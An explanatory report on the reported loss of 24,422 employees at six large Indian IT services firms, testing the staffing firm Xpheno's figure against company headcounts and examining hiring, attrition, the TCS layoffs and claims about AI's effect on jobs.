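# The reported loss of 24,422 employees at six large Indian IT firms

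## The six companies and how they earn money from staff

In October 2026 Indian news outlets reported that six of the country's large information technology (IT) services companies had lost a combined 24,422 employees in a year. Xpheno, a staffing firm in Bengaluru, produced the count, which covered Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), Infosys, HCLTech, Wipro, Tech Mahindra and LTIMindtree. The reports cited artificial intelligence (AI) and cost-cutting as key reasons. *Indian IT Headcount Falls 3% in 2026* (2026), a report in the Malayalam-language newspaper Mathrubhumi, put the drop at 3 per cent, with more people leaving IT and engineering jobs than entering them.

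The companies' own totals appear to show a gain rather than a loss. According to Business Standard's *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak* (2026), the five largest of the six together gained 16,055 employees between April and September 2026.

Headcount is the number of people on a company's payroll on a given date. Net addition is the change in headcount over a period, and it is negative when more people leave than join. Indian companies report both by financial year, which runs from April to March and is named after the year it ends in, so FY27 is April 2026 to March 2027. H1 FY27 is the first half of that year, and Q2 FY27 is the second quarter, July to September 2026.

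### The firms

India's technology exports rose from $233.3 billion in FY25 to $264.4 billion in FY26, according to Nasscom, the trade association, cited in Business Standard's *India's software services exports boom leaves IT companies behind* (2026). The six firms are among the largest Indian companies in this trade. They report revenue in crores of rupees (one crore is ten million).

- TCS, part of the Tata group, is the largest. It had 598,056 employees on 30 September 2026 and revenue of Rs 73,188 crore in Q2 FY27, according to Prokerala's *TCS Q2 net profit jumps 4 pc to Rs 13,884 crore* (2026).
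- Infosys, of Bengaluru, had 332,542 employees on the same date, a figure that EconoTimes' *Infosys Adds 4,480 Employees as IT Services Attrition Falls to 12.7%* (2026) took from the company's fact sheet.
- HCLTech reached a record 230,339 employees, as reported in Prokerala's *HCLTech adds 6,450 employees in Q2, highest quarterly hiring in 16 quarters* (2026). Its revenue for the previous quarter, April to June, was Rs 34,579 crore, according to ANI's *HCLTech Workforce Declines 3,292 in Q1* (2026).
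- Wipro had Q2 revenue of Rs 24,752.7 crore, according to Prokerala's *Wipro Q2 net profit falls to Rs 3,200 crore* (2026). It was the only one of the five largest firms whose headcount fell in that quarter.
- Tech Mahindra, part of the Mahindra group, added 1,928 employees in Q2, its first increase in a year.
- LTM, the former LTIMindtree, is much smaller than TCS or Infosys, with 88,835 employees at the end of September and Q2 revenue of Rs 11,808 crore, or $1.24 billion, according to Prokerala's *LTM Q2 profit slips 5 pc sequentially to Rs 1,398 crore* (2026).

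LTM's recent change of name may cause confusion. The company, part of the Larsen & Toubro group, was formed by the merger of L&T Infotech and Mindtree (Rediff, *LTIMindtree Rebrands as LTM Limited*). It changed its brand from LTIMindtree to LTM on 11 February 2026 (LTM, *LTIMindtree Introduces New Brand Identity and Positioning*, 2026). Its new legal name, LTM Limited, took effect on the stock exchange on 17 April (National Stock Exchange of India, *Change in name of LTIMindtree Limited*, 2026).

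Revenue in rupees is a poor guide to how much work these firms are doing, because most of their clients pay in foreign currency. Wipro's revenue rose 9 per cent in rupees over the year to Q2 FY27, but its IT services revenue rose only 0.3 per cent in dollars and 0.6 per cent in constant currency, which strips out exchange-rate movements. Nearly all of the apparent growth came from a weaker rupee. A reader who compared the 9 per cent rise with Wipro's shrinking workforce might wrongly credit AI with a large jump in productivity, even though clients were paying almost the same as before.

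### What they sell

The firms build, test and run computer systems for other companies, such as banks, retailers and telephone operators. Developers write new software, and testers check it for faults before it goes into use, either by hand or with automated scripts. Maintenance teams then correct errors and make small changes, often for many years. Infrastructure support covers the servers, networks and other equipment the software runs on. Much of this support is what the industry calls L1 and L2 work. L1 staff answer users' requests and solve routine problems, and L2 staff handle those that need more technical knowledge.

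The firms also sell back-office work, in which their employees run a client's administrative processes. A typical example is accounts payable, which means checking and paying suppliers' invoices.

Most of the clients are in the United States and Europe. Kumar's *US IT Jobs Fall To Lowest Level Since 2015* describes Indian IT companies as heavily dependent on American technology spending. Europe provides more than a quarter of Wipro's revenue. A foreign company can also do such work in India without hiring any of the six, by opening a global capability centre (GCC), an office it owns and staffs itself.

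### Selling hours across a wage gap

The business began with the gap between wages in India and wages in clients' home countries. Kashish, who presents a series on company earnings calls for the Indian stockbroker Zerodha, describes the old pitch as taking work that costs $150 an hour in New York, giving it to engineers in Bengaluru who cost a fraction of that, and keeping the difference. The client gets part of the difference too, because an Indian firm wins the contract by charging less than a supplier in the client's country would. Some employees still work at or near the client's offices, where wages are higher, but the saving depends on doing most of the work in India.

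Under a time-and-materials contract, the traditional form, the client pays for the hours that the supplier's staff work, at an agreed rate for each grade of employee. Under some newer, outcome-based contracts, the client pays for a defined result, however many hours it takes. Clients are also claiming a share of the savings from AI on existing work, and the resulting fall in price is known as AI deflation.

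No firm can bill all of its people all of the time. Utilisation is the share of employees, or of their working time, that the firm bills to clients. The bench consists of employees whom the firm pays but has not currently assigned to a client project. They may be waiting for one to start, or training for it. With hourly billing, revenue follows from four quantities:

revenue = headcount × utilisation × hours per billed employee × hourly rate

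A hypothetical firm has 1,000 employees, with 800 of them on client projects, so its utilisation is 80 per cent. Each of the 800 bills 1,800 hours a year at $25 an hour, which gives the firm annual revenue of $36 million. To increase revenue by 10 per cent, to $39.6 million, at the same rate, hours and utilisation, the firm needs 10 per cent more staff, or 1,100 employees with 880 on projects.

The firm could reach the same revenue without hiring by moving 80 people from the bench to projects, which would raise utilisation to 88 per cent. That works for a year or so, but another 10 per cent of growth by the same method would push utilisation to almost 97 per cent and leave 32 people for everything else, including training and starting new contracts. A third round would need more people than the firm has. Higher rates would help, but rivals with the same access to Indian engineers limit what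 a firm can charge, so growth over any long period required hiring.

Firms deliberately keep a bench of idle employees, even though it costs money. TCS's chief financial officer, Samir Seksaria, told analysts in October 2026 that the company had "invested in a higher bench and increased hiring of subcontractors". A subcontractor works on a project but is self-employed or on another firm's payroll, and so does not appear in headcount. Firms pay for both because employees on the bench may lack the skills a client needs or be in the wrong place. For example, a Java programmer in Chennai cannot help a client who needs a cloud security specialist in Texas next week. Business Standard attributed the recent rise in subcontracting costs partly to tougher US visa policies, which have pushed the firms to hire more people locally.

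Subcontractors make it harder to judge the industry's health from headcount, because their hours add to revenue without adding to headcount.

Revenue per employee, a firm's revenue divided by its headcount, gives an idea of what the firms charge. TCS's Q2 revenue, multiplied by four to annualize it, comes to about Rs 4.9 million per employee. That is roughly $51,500 at 95 rupees to the dollar, the approximate rate in LTM's results. The same calculation gives about $56,000 for LTM and, using June-quarter figures, about $65,000 for HCLTech. At the New York price of $150 an hour, one worker would bring in $51,500 in under nine weeks of full-time work. The averages include people on the bench and staff who never bill a client, so they understate what an assigned engineer earns for the firm.

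### The staffing pyramid

Part of the profit comes from the wage gap between countries, and the rest depends on the mix of junior and senior staff. A typical project has a few managers and architects at the top, experienced engineers below them, and a wide base of freshers, who are graduates in their first jobs, usually hired from a college campus. The industry calls this the staffing pyramid. Freshers earn low salaries, and once they have had some training, the firm can bill clients for their routine coding, testing and support while senior staff check their work.

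Suppose the hypothetical firm employs 600 juniors on $4,000 a year, 300 mid-level engineers on $15,000 and 100 seniors on $35,000. Its wage bill is $10.4 million. If it then stops entry-level recruitment for several years while its staff gain experience and promotions, it might have 400 juniors, 400 mid-level engineers and 200 seniors. The headcount is still 1,000, but the wage bill has risen about 40 per cent, to $14.6 million. Unless clients pay higher rates for the more experienced team, the increase reduces profit by the same amount.

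So the pyramid depends on people leaving as well as on a steady supply of freshers. When someone above the base resigns, the firm can promote a more junior employee and hire a fresher at the bottom. Attrition is the share of employees who leave in a year, though these firms usually report only voluntary departures, not dismissals. At TCS the rate in IT services was 13.3 per cent for the twelve months to September 2026, and at Infosys it was 12.7 per cent.

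A firm may recruit on campuses even while it shrinks, so news of a large campus intake is weak evidence that it is growing. HCLTech hired 1,056 fresh graduates between April and June 2026, while its headcount fell by 3,292. In the next quarter, it hired 6,136, and its headcount rose by 6,450.

Executives have begun to argue that revenue no longer grows in proportion to staff. HCLTech's chief executive, C. Vijayakumar, told analysts during FY26 that the company's revenue had grown 4 to 5 per cent over the previous couple of years without any growth in headcount. Kashish also points to Coforge, a smaller Indian IT firm, whose revenue rose by roughly 30 per cent in FY26 while its employee costs rose by only about 20 per cent. The Coforge comparison is less direct, because employee costs depend on pay and seniority as well as headcount. A firm that hired many freshers could show the same gap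 even if each person did the same amount of work as before.

Gaurav Vasu, chief executive of the research firm UnearthInsight, sees less of a break between headcount and revenue, and calls the relationship "largely still linear". He expects the five largest firms to add fewer than 30,000 to 40,000 people in FY27, which he puts at 3 to 4 per cent of their staff, while industry revenue grows 2 to 4 per cent. His percentages look a little high, because 40,000 is 3.4 per cent of the roughly 1.16 million people at TCS, Infosys and HCLTech alone, and including Wipro and Tech Mahindra would lower that share. The corrected range would still be close to revenue growth.

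Vijayakumar's observation may well be right for HCLTech, and Vasu's for the five firms together, but neither establishes the cause. Revenue can grow faster than headcount because AI lets each engineer do more, or because a firm keeps a smaller bench, charges a higher hourly rate or uses more subcontractors.

### Xpheno and its interest in the numbers

Firms fill the base of the pyramid through campus recruitment. For the layers above it, they promote their own people or make lateral hires, experienced workers who come from another employer, and they often pay a recruiter to find them. Xpheno is one such recruiter. Revelio Labs (2026), a company that compiles workforce data, lists it as a human resources services firm, founded in 2016, with about 947 employees in December 2025. Revelio classifies 53 per cent of those employees as working in engineering. That share would be unusually high for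 a firm that only recruits, which suggests that Xpheno also employs engineers and hires them out to clients.

A recruiter can use hiring data to advise employers on pay and shortages, and every news story that quotes the figures publicizes the firm to managers who buy its services. But a staffing firm loses business when employers stop hiring, so it has little to gain from general pessimism. It gains more when large companies shed generalists and compete for specialists, two points that Mathrubhumi paired in its Malayalam headline. If Xpheno does hire out engineers, it would also benefit when IT companies replaced permanent staff with subcontractors.

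This is a reason to examine how Xpheno arrived at 24,422, though it is not evidence that the firm miscounted. The companies' own quarterly headcounts offer an independent check.

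## What the figure of 24,422 counts and whether company reports match it

The figure of 24,422 does not match the companies' reports if it means the fall in total headcount at the six firms. The five largest firms together had about 6,000 more employees in September 2026 than a year earlier. For the six firms to have lost 24,422 employees overall, the sixth, LTM, would have to have lost about 30,000 in that year, or a quarter of its staff.

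Xpheno may have counted a narrower group of workers or added up the losses only at companies that shrank. It does not appear to have published its method, so both explanations are hypotheses.

### What is known about Xpheno's count

Mathrubhumi published its account on 22 October 2026. The headline and summary place the fall in IT and engineering divisions, but they give no start date, end date or source for the count. The "2026" in the headline could mean the calendar year so far or the year in which Xpheno released the data.

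The source of the data matters because the headcounts companies report include staff in every country and every kind of job, even graduates who joined the week before. If Xpheno built its own count from workers' online profiles or its recruitment records, it could easily have missed some of these people.

Xpheno appears to have used both kinds of data in the past. In 2024 it compared headcounts at eight large IT firms and found that six, including TCS, Infosys and Cognizant, had fewer employees than a year earlier. Business Insider India's *IT bellwethers slash headcount in FY24 but Indian techies find a home* put the fall across the top firms at 75,000. *Top five IT firms shed nearly 7k jobs in FY26*, a press report reposted by Visit in Rajasthan, gives a loss of over 69,000 jobs for FY24. The two totals may cover different firms, but they are close, so Xpheno's comparison probably used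 the companies' published headcounts.

A year later Xpheno released much more detailed data on people with over 15 years' experience. It counted more than 7,700 who had left seven IT firms in twelve months, about 4 per cent of a pool of 205,000. According to Rediff (2025), 48 per cent of them had moved to senior roles at GCCs and 43 per cent to other IT services firms. Quarterly headcounts don't show where people go next, so Xpheno must have had records of individuals. These most likely came from online professional profiles, though a recruiter also keeps its own files on candidates.

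Xpheno's figure of 24,422 must be either a net change in headcount or a count of departures from some limited group, because far more people than that leave the six firms in a year. At an attrition rate of 13.3 per cent, TCS alone loses close to 80,000 people a year and replaces most of them.

### Headcount by company

The table gives the number of employees at the end of each month. Figures marked "about" are estimates, and a dash means the number was missing from the press reports used for the table.

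| Company | June 2025 | Sept 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 | Sept 2026 | Change, Sept 2025 to Sept 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCS | 613,069 | 593,314 | 584,519 | 593,798 | 598,056 | +4,742 |
| Infosys | under 324,000 | 331,991 | about 328,000 | 328,062 | 332,542 | +551 |
| HCLTech | – | 226,640 | 227,181 | 223,889 | 230,339 | +3,699 |
| Wipro | 233,232 | 235,492 | – | 243,044 | 236,328 | +836 |
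| Tech Mahindra | – | 152,714 | – | about 146,900 | about 148,900 | about −3,900 |
| Total for these five | 1,541,757 | 1,540,151 | about 1,530,100 | about 1,535,700 | about 1,546,100 | about +6,000 |
| LTM | – | – | – | – | 88,835 | – |

Several of the numbers were calculated backwards from a later headcount. Dhruvaraj (2026), in *TCS adds 4,458 employees in Q2, on boards 10,000 freshers*, reported that TCS gained 9,279 employees between April and June and 4,258 between July and September. (The 4,458 in the headline is an error.) Subtracting the July to September gain from 598,056 gives the June headcount, and subtracting the April to June gain from that gives the March headcount. Bloomberg's *AI Push Drives Record Job Cuts at Top India Private Employer TCS* (2025) reported that headcount fell by 19,755 in the July to September quarter of 2025, counting both resignations and dismissals.

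DQ India's *Top Indian IT firms see net loss of nearly 3,000 employees* lists headcounts for September and December 2025. It includes L&T Technology Services instead of LTIMindtree, so its headline total covers a different set of six firms from Xpheno's. Subtracting the other five companies' headcounts from the September total leaves 593,314 employees for TCS.

The Telugu newspaper Andhra Jyothy (2026) reported that Wipro's headcount fell by 6,716 in Q2 FY27, to 236,328. Wipro's June 2025 figure is its September 2025 headcount minus the gain of 2,260 that Deccan Herald reported for that quarter. There is a small doubt about whether the Wipro figures all cover the same people, because Baroda eTrade describes the 235,492 employees in September 2025 as IT services staff, while Andhra Jyothy describes its figure as the total. If the 2026 figure covers more of the company, Wipro's gain of 836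 since September 2025 may be a small loss.

Tech Mahindra's 2026 headcount is an estimate from totals for the five firms:

- DQ India's table gives them 1,540,151 employees in September 2025, without L&T Technology Services.
- Business Standard reported a gain of 3,097 over the six months before that, which means they started FY26 with 1,537,054.
- They lost 6,981 over FY26, according to Visit in Rajasthan, and gained 16,055 in H1 FY27. That brings them to 1,546,128 in September 2026.
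- TCS, Infosys, HCLTech and Wipro account for 1,397,265 of these, which leaves about 148,900 for Tech Mahindra.

Tech Mahindra was the only one of the five to shrink over the year to September 2026.

### How far the press totals agree

Reports on the five largest firms differ from each other, but by much less than they differ from Xpheno's figure. For FY26, IANS's *Top IT firms’ hiring turns negative as headcount falls over 7,000* gives a loss of 7,389, 408 more than the total in Visit in Rajasthan. Using the larger loss lowers the gain over the year to September 2026 from 5,977 to 5,569.

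Coverage of the December 2025 quarter has a similar discrepancy. DQ India's table implies that the five firms lost 2,938 employees, while People Matters gives 2,174. Differences of a few hundred can arise when one outlet uses a revised figure or leaves out a subsidiary.

The disagreement about H1 FY27 is larger and occurs within a single Business Standard article, which gives a total of 16,055 but also cites Gaurav Vasu of UnearthInsight as putting the net addition at 11,000 to 12,000. TCS and HCLTech alone gained 16,695 employees together. For Vasu to be right, Infosys, Wipro and Tech Mahindra would have had to lose around 5,000 people combined. They lost only 308 in the second quarter, and Infosys was nearly flat in the first, so almost all of the loss would have had to come from Wipro and Tech Mahindra between April and June.

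Vasu's estimate is also hard to reconcile with other data from UnearthInsight. The research firm puts freshers at 60 to 65 per cent of the net addition and their number at over 12,000 to 13,000, which implies a net addition of at least 18,000. Business Standard's 16,055 is the better figure. Even on Vasu's estimate, the five firms would have grown by 500 to 1,900 people over the year to September 2026.

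### Different dates

A count that began in June 2025 would include the quarter in which TCS's headcount fell by 19,755. It might also fit the timing of Xpheno's release. Mathrubhumi's story appeared a day before EconoTimes covered Infosys's September headcount and Business Standard published its total for the five firms, so Xpheno may not have had September figures for every company. If so, June 2026 would be the natural end date.

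TCS's headcount fell by 19,271 between June 2025 and June 2026, but Wipro's grew by 9,812 and Infosys's by more than 4,000. SightsIn Plus put the five firms' combined loss in the July to September 2025 quarter at 1,606, because gains elsewhere had offset most of the fall at TCS. Over the year to June 2026, the five firms' combined headcount fell by about 6,000, a quarter of Xpheno's figure.

Measuring between other dates does not produce a fall of 24,422 either. The largest fall in the five-firm total between any two quarter-ends from March 2025 to September 2026 was about 12,000, about half that number, from June 2025 to March 2026. The five firms gained about 8,900 people between December 2025 and September 2026, so the figure also does not match if "2026" in Mathrubhumi's headline means the calendar year so far.

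LTM is unlikely to account for the rest. Outsource Accelerator's *India's IT hiring drops 72% as AI drives $283Bn outsourcing sector shift* reported that all six firms together gained 3,847 employees between April and June 2025. The five without LTM gained 4,703 in that quarter, so LTM's headcount fell by about 860. To explain Xpheno's figure, LTM would have had to lose about 18,000 people over the year to June 2026. That is nearly as many as left TCS in its record quarter, and LTM is about a seventh of TCS's size.

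### The reported 3 per cent fall

Mathrubhumi's 3 per cent is a useful clue to what Xpheno counted. The six firms employ about 1.63 million people, and 24,422 is only 1.5 per cent of that. If the percentage and the number describe the same workers, Xpheno started with a group of about 814,000:

24,422 ÷ 0.03 ≈ 814,000

Even if Xpheno or the newspaper rounded the percentage, the two numbers do not fit the six firms' full payroll. Anything from 2.5 to 3.5 per cent would round to 3, which allows a starting group of between about 698,000 and 977,000. The upper end is only 60 per cent of the firms' staff.

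They may instead describe different things, for example a 3 per cent fall across a larger set of companies and a loss of 24,422 employees at the six named firms.

In the same week's coverage, Neeti Sharma, chief executive of the staffing firm TeamLease Digital, told Business Standard that overall IT hiring had declined by 3 per cent. This does not confirm Xpheno's 3 per cent figure, because headcount can rise while hiring falls, as long as more people join than leave.

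### Adding up only the firms that shrank

In FY26, the year to March 2026, TCS lost 23,460 employees and Tech Mahindra lost 1,108. Their combined loss of 24,568 is 146 more than Xpheno's figure. The two companies had roughly 760,000 employees at the start of that year, so the fall was about 3.2 per cent. Both results are close to the reported numbers and use only the companies' own headcounts.

There are still good reasons to doubt it. Companies publish exact headcounts, so a sum of them should match exactly. Xpheno would also have had to release figures in October that ended in March, although two more quarters of data were available for some of the firms, and ignore a combined gain of 17,587 employees at Infosys, HCLTech and Wipro.

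If this is what happened, 24,422 is the number of employees lost only at the firms that shrank, and the six companies together did not lose that many.

### Leaving out staff who came through acquisitions

When an IT company buys another business, its headcount rises even though it has created no new jobs. People Matters attributed most of the gains at the large firms between April and December 2025 to mergers and acquisitions, and said several companies would otherwise have reported flat or falling headcounts.

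A recruiter interested in hiring might well exclude acquired staff. Between June and December 2025, the four largest firms after TCS gained about 26,400 people. If about 18,000 of them had joined through acquisitions and Xpheno excluded them, the loss over the year to June 2026 would be about 24,400.

That is a large number of acquired employees, and the companies were also recruiting heavily on campuses. Excluding acquisitions would not explain the 3 per cent either, because the starting group would still be the six firms' whole workforce. The explanation is even less plausible for the year to September 2026, because Xpheno would have had to exclude about 30,000 people.

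### Counting only some workers

Xpheno may have counted only staff based in India. If so, the five firms would have had to add about 30,000 staff abroad for their total to rise by 6,000 while headcount in India fell by 24,422 over the year to September 2026. The local hiring that followed tougher US visa policies does not help explain such an increase, because Business Standard reported that hiring as subcontracting, and headcount excludes subcontractors. Dhruvaraj reported that TCS was using more subcontractors in India as well as overseas.

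Recent headcount growth seems to have come largely from freshers, most of them hired in India. Most of the work is also done there, so the firms probably have well over 814,000 staff in India. An India-only count is possible, but it fits neither clue well.

Mathrubhumi mentions IT and engineering divisions, which suggests that the count may instead be limited to certain types of job. Infosys offers the best test because it publishes a breakdown. In September 2026 it had 314,508 software professionals, about 95 per cent of its staff, and 18,034 people in sales and support. If the other firms are similar, excluding sales and support would still leave about 1.5 million employees.

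Infosys's software professionals also increased by 4,469 during the quarter, nearly all of the company's growth, which makes it hard to argue that technical staff were shrinking while other departments expanded. However, the Infosys category is very broad because it includes everyone outside sales and support. Xpheno may have used a narrower definition of IT and engineering work, covering about half of the six firms' employees. Some technical groups may well be shrinking within a growing total. Sharma said replacement hiring was below layoffs in several kinds of routine technical work, particularly among people with five to twelve years' experience.

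The 3 per cent figure would be easier to explain if the count came from online profiles. Not every employee has a profile, and some profiles are too vague to classify by job. If about half the staff had usable profiles, the starting group would be around 814,000, as the 3 per cent requires. Xpheno's 2025 data on senior staff includes years of experience and next employers, which is the kind of information profiles contain.

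Such a count could also turn a gain into a loss if it missed many new graduates, who may take months to create a profile or add their first employer to it. The number of freshers is large enough to make this plausible. Between April and September 2026:

- TCS took on about 24,000 freshers, according to Dhruvaraj.
- Infosys took on between 8,000 and a little over 10,000. Business Standard gives 8,000 for the half-year. EconoTimes, citing Moneycontrol, gives 8,000 for the second quarter alone and reports that the company had passed half of its annual target of 20,000.
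- HCLTech took on 7,192, from the quarterly figures in Prokerala.
- Wipro took on about 1,000.

These four firms therefore hired at least 40,000 freshers in six months, while headcount at all five rose by only 16,055. Without the new graduates, the five firms would have shrunk by at least 24,000 people.

That number is probably close to 24,422 by coincidence, because it covers six months and Xpheno's figure covers a year. In the previous six months, the five firms' headcount fell by about 10,000 even with freshers included, so a full-year count that excluded new freshers would show a loss of 34,000 or more. Xpheno may have found a smaller loss because its data included some of the freshers or covered only part of the other staff.

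Profile counts can also understate the fall, because people who lose their jobs sometimes keep listing their old employer until they find a new one. Xpheno's figure may still reflect a real decline among experienced staff, but its accuracy depends on how Xpheno corrects for late updates by new graduates and people who have left.

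## How hiring, resignations and dismissals change the workforce

A company can shrink by thousands of people in a year without dismissing anyone, because employees resign all the time and the company may not replace them all. Five quantities determine its headcount at the end of any period:

closing headcount = opening headcount + hires + staff gained in acquisitions − resignations and retirements − dismissals

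The six firms employ about 1.6 million people. At an attrition rate of 13 per cent, close to the current rates at TCS, Infosys and HCLTech, about 208,000 of them leave voluntarily each year. Replacing 88 per cent of those people, or about 183,000, would be enough to reduce the firms' combined headcount by about 25,000, which is roughly Xpheno's figure.

Small changes in the replacement rate have a large effect on headcount, since each percentage point equals about 2,080 people. If the firms replaced 95 per cent of leavers, headcount would fall by about 10,000, while at 101 per cent it would grow by about 2,080.

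A change in attrition has a similar effect. Infosys's attrition rate fell from 14.3 per cent in the year to September 2025 to 12.7 per cent in the year to September 2026, according to EconoTimes. In a workforce of about 332,000, that is about 5,300 fewer resignations. Infosys's headcount rose by 551 over the same year, so with the same hiring and the old attrition rate it would have fallen by nearly 5,000.

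Lower attrition means fewer openings for people looking for work, but it doesn't shrink the workforce, because the employees who would have left are still there. Some commentators get this the wrong way round. Sarthak Sharma, founder of ModxComputers, told The Mainstream (*TCS workforce shrinks again, signalling deeper stress in India’s IT job market*, 2026) that attrition in Indian IT had dropped from 20–22 per cent in FY22 to about 11–13 per cent in FY25, and that the resulting lack of demand for replacements had caused a "natural contraction of net employee additions".

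Low attrition limits how fast a firm can shrink without dismissals. With annual attrition of 21 per cent, a firm can cut its staff by a tenth in a year by replacing about half of its leavers. At 12 per cent, it could replace only one in six to make the same cut.

A firm can't choose who resigns. If it has too many project managers and too few cloud engineers, the cloud engineers may leave first because other employers want them.

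### The TCS cuts

On 27 July 2025 TCS said it would release about 2 per cent of its workforce over the year. The Week's *TCS to lay off over 12 000 employees this year* (2025) put the number at 12,261, most of them in the middle and senior grades. Business Today's *TCS slashing jobs this year* (2025) reported that some junior employees were also at risk, particularly those who had long been on the bench, without a project. In its last major round of dismissals, in 2012, the company let go about 2,500 people for underperformance, People Matters reported.

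TCS presented the cuts as part of becoming a "future-ready organization", an effort that also included investing in AI and new markets. In its statement, quoted by The American Bazaar, the company said it had been retraining and reassigning staff and would release those "whose deployment may not be feasible", meaning people for whom it could not find a suitable role.

TCS's chief executive, K. Krithivasan, denied that AI was the cause of the job cuts. He told the news site Moneycontrol that they were meant "to address skills for the future" and were "not because we need less people", according to Evertiq's *India’s TCS to cut 12,000 jobs as it seeks to become ‘future-ready’* (2025). Republic World's *TCS To Slash 2% Of Global Staff By 2025* quotes a more specific denial that the cuts were a response to a 20 per cent productivity gain from AI.

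The attrition figures give some support to the skills explanation. Around 80,000 people resign from TCS each year, so it could have cut 12,261 jobs without paying severance by leaving about 15 per cent of those vacancies unfilled. Dismissals make more sense if the company wanted particular people to leave.

TCS may have chosen senior staff for dismissal partly because they are expensive, and not only because of their skills. In TCS's *Earnings Conference Call* (2025) for the July to September quarter, chief financial officer Samir Seksaria told analysts that rebalancing the mix of senior and junior staff had added 0.4 percentage points to the operating margin. The gain was worth about Rs 260 crore on that quarter's revenue.

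Krithivasan's claim that TCS did not need fewer people is harder to accept. Headcount fell by 23,460 in FY26, nearly twice the planned number of dismissals, so the company must also have decided not to replace many people who left in other ways. People Matters' *TCS workforce shrinks by 24,000 in FY26, says layoffs over* reports that Sudeep Kunnumal, the chief human resources officer, acknowledged that restructuring did not explain the whole fall. It also links some voluntary departures to tighter rules on time spent on the bench.

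### How many people TCS dismissed

TCS's headcount fell by 19,755 between July and September 2025, a net figure that reflects hiring and resignations as well as dismissals. Kunnumal told analysts that the company had released 1 per cent of its workforce, or about 6,000 people, under the restructuring programme. Business Standard later described the net fall as a decision to lay off nearly 20,000 people.

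TCS disclosed enough about this quarter to estimate its hiring, resignations and dismissals. People Matters reported that the company honoured 18,500 job offers. Voluntary attrition was 13.3 per cent over the previous twelve months, or about 20,000 resignations a quarter.

| TCS, July to September 2025 | People |
|---|---|
| Opening headcount | 613,069 |
| Hires | +18,500 |
| Resignations (estimate) | about −20,000 |
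| Releases under the restructuring programme | about −6,000 |
| Other departures (remainder) | about −12,000 |
| Closing headcount | 593,314 |

The remainder is twice as large as the announced releases. Kunnumal partly explained it on the October call, saying that TCS had also let people go under its regular performance and bench policies. The company did not count these employees in the 1 per cent.

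Extra resignations probably don't explain the other 12,000 departures. About 32,000 people would have had to resign in three months, an annual rate of 21 per cent. But the twelve-month attrition rate fell that quarter, so the resignation rate must have been lower than in the same quarter of 2024. If most of the remaining departures were people dismissed for poor performance or because they had no project, TCS dismissed up to 18,000 people in the quarter, three times as many as it attributed to restructuring. The number would be lower if some of them retired or their contracts expired, or if more people resigned than estimated.

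TCS's headcount fell by another 11,151 in the next quarter, October to December. Kunnumal said in TCS's *Earnings Conference Call* (2026) that the company had released about 1,800 more people, only 16 per cent of the fall. Voluntary attrition had risen slightly to 13.5 per cent, which works out to nearly 20,000 resignations a quarter. Unless TCS also dismissed many people for other reasons, it hired only about half as many as resigned.

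The two disclosures add up to about 7,800 employees released, short of the 12,261 that TCS had announced. Executives said repeatedly that they were not pursuing a target. In April 2026, Krithivasan said the programme was complete, in TCS's *Financial Results Q4 & Full Year FY 2026 Conference Call* (2026). TCS booked no one-off charge for the programme between January and March, which suggests that it released few more employees in those months, though earlier provisions could have covered some releases.

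People Matters' *TCS to Wipro* cites a Times of India report that more than 12,000 of the employees who left in the nine months to December 2025 were middle or senior managers. That is higher than the figure of 7,800 releases, but the two can be consistent if the 12,000 includes managers who resigned or lost their jobs under the ordinary performance rules.

### Severance and the union's claims

TCS promised severance pay, counselling, help finding another job and insurance support to the people it let go, according to People Matters. Kunnumal said the severance terms were better than industry standards but did not give a formula.

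According to its accounts, TCS set aside Rs 1,135 crore for severance in the July to September quarter, or about Rs 1.9 million for each of the 6,000 people. Its total employee costs that quarter were Rs 38,606 crore, or around Rs 640,000 per employee, so the average payment equaled roughly nine months of the average employee's cost. Middle and senior staff earn more than the average, so for most of them the payment would have covered less than nine months' pay.

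*TCS headcount falls by nearly 20,000 in Q2 FY26* (Jaswal, 2025) reports that the Nascent Information Technology Employees Senate (NITES), a union for IT workers, accused TCS of underreporting the cuts. Its president, Harpreet Singh Saluja, argued that the departures could not have been routine because voluntary attrition had declined. The estimate above supports that argument. It does not show that TCS concealed the other dismissals, since Kunnumal mentioned them on the call, though he gave no number.

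The union also alleged that TCS had forced people to resign, according to Outlook Business' *TCS Cut Nearly 20,000 Jobs in Q2, Union Alleges Forced Resignations*. If a company records a forced resignation as voluntary, it counts towards attrition and not towards dismissals.

The attrition rate at TCS fell in the July to September quarter, so resignations under pressure were probably not widespread then. The rate rose to 13.7 per cent by March 2026, while the rate at Infosys was falling. The increase since September amounts to about 2,400 extra resignations over a year. Some of these people may have left under pressure, but others may have left because they expected to be dismissed, or because of pay. TCS raised salaries for about 80 per cent of its staff in September 2025, but senior executives had to wait until April 2026.

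Outlook Business reports that several Reddit users claimed TCS had let go of around 40,000 employees by the end of September 2025. That cannot be right for the quarter in which the programme began. TCS hired 18,500 people that quarter and its workforce fell by 19,755, so only about 38,000 people left for any reason, including ordinary resignations. Kunnumal called the online figures "extremely exaggerated". His predecessor, Milind Lakkad, had already rejected reports of 50,000 to 80,000 layoffs.

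### The return to growth at TCS

TCS lost a net 30,906 employees in the last two quarters of 2025, a total also reported in IANS's *TCS attrition edges up to 13.7 pc in Q4 FY26*. The company's workforce then grew by 2,356 in the quarter to March 2026, 9,279 in the quarter to June and 4,258 in the quarter to September. Business Today's *TCS adds 4,258 employees in Q2, marks third quarter of headcount addition* (2026) gives an attrition rate of 13.3 per cent for the year to September, down from 13.6 per cent three months earlier.

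The three increases total 15,893, about half of the earlier loss, but TCS did not necessarily rehire the kinds of people it had released. Kunnumal said in TCS's *Transcript for Earnings Conference Call* (2026) for April to June that 14,000 campus graduates had joined in that quarter. Without the roughly 24,000 new graduates who joined between April and September, headcount would have fallen by about 10,000 in those six months.

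An analyst on the same call asked why TCS was hiring when many people expected AI to reduce white-collar employment. Krithivasan replied that he did not expect an overall decline, because people would move into other roles such as training and testing AI models. He also cited the rise in headcount as evidence against a severe contraction, but this evidence is weak because the rise depended on hiring graduates, many of whom were probably still in training when he spoke.

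### Falls at the other firms

According to reports on their headcounts, none of the other four large firms announced a programme like TCS's, but each firm's headcount fell substantially in at least one quarter. The table compares these falls with the number of people who probably resigned. The last column shows how much hiring, as a share of resignations, each firm would have needed to end the quarter at its reported headcount if it had dismissed nobody.

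| Firm and quarter | Change in headcount | Resignations (estimate) | Share replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| HCLTech, April to June 2026 | −3,292 | 7,200 | 54% |
| Infosys, January to March 2026 | about −9,000 | 10,800 | 17% |
| Wipro, July to September 2026 | −6,716 | 7,800 | 14% |
| Tech Mahindra, October to December 2025 | −3,098 | 4,900 | 37% |

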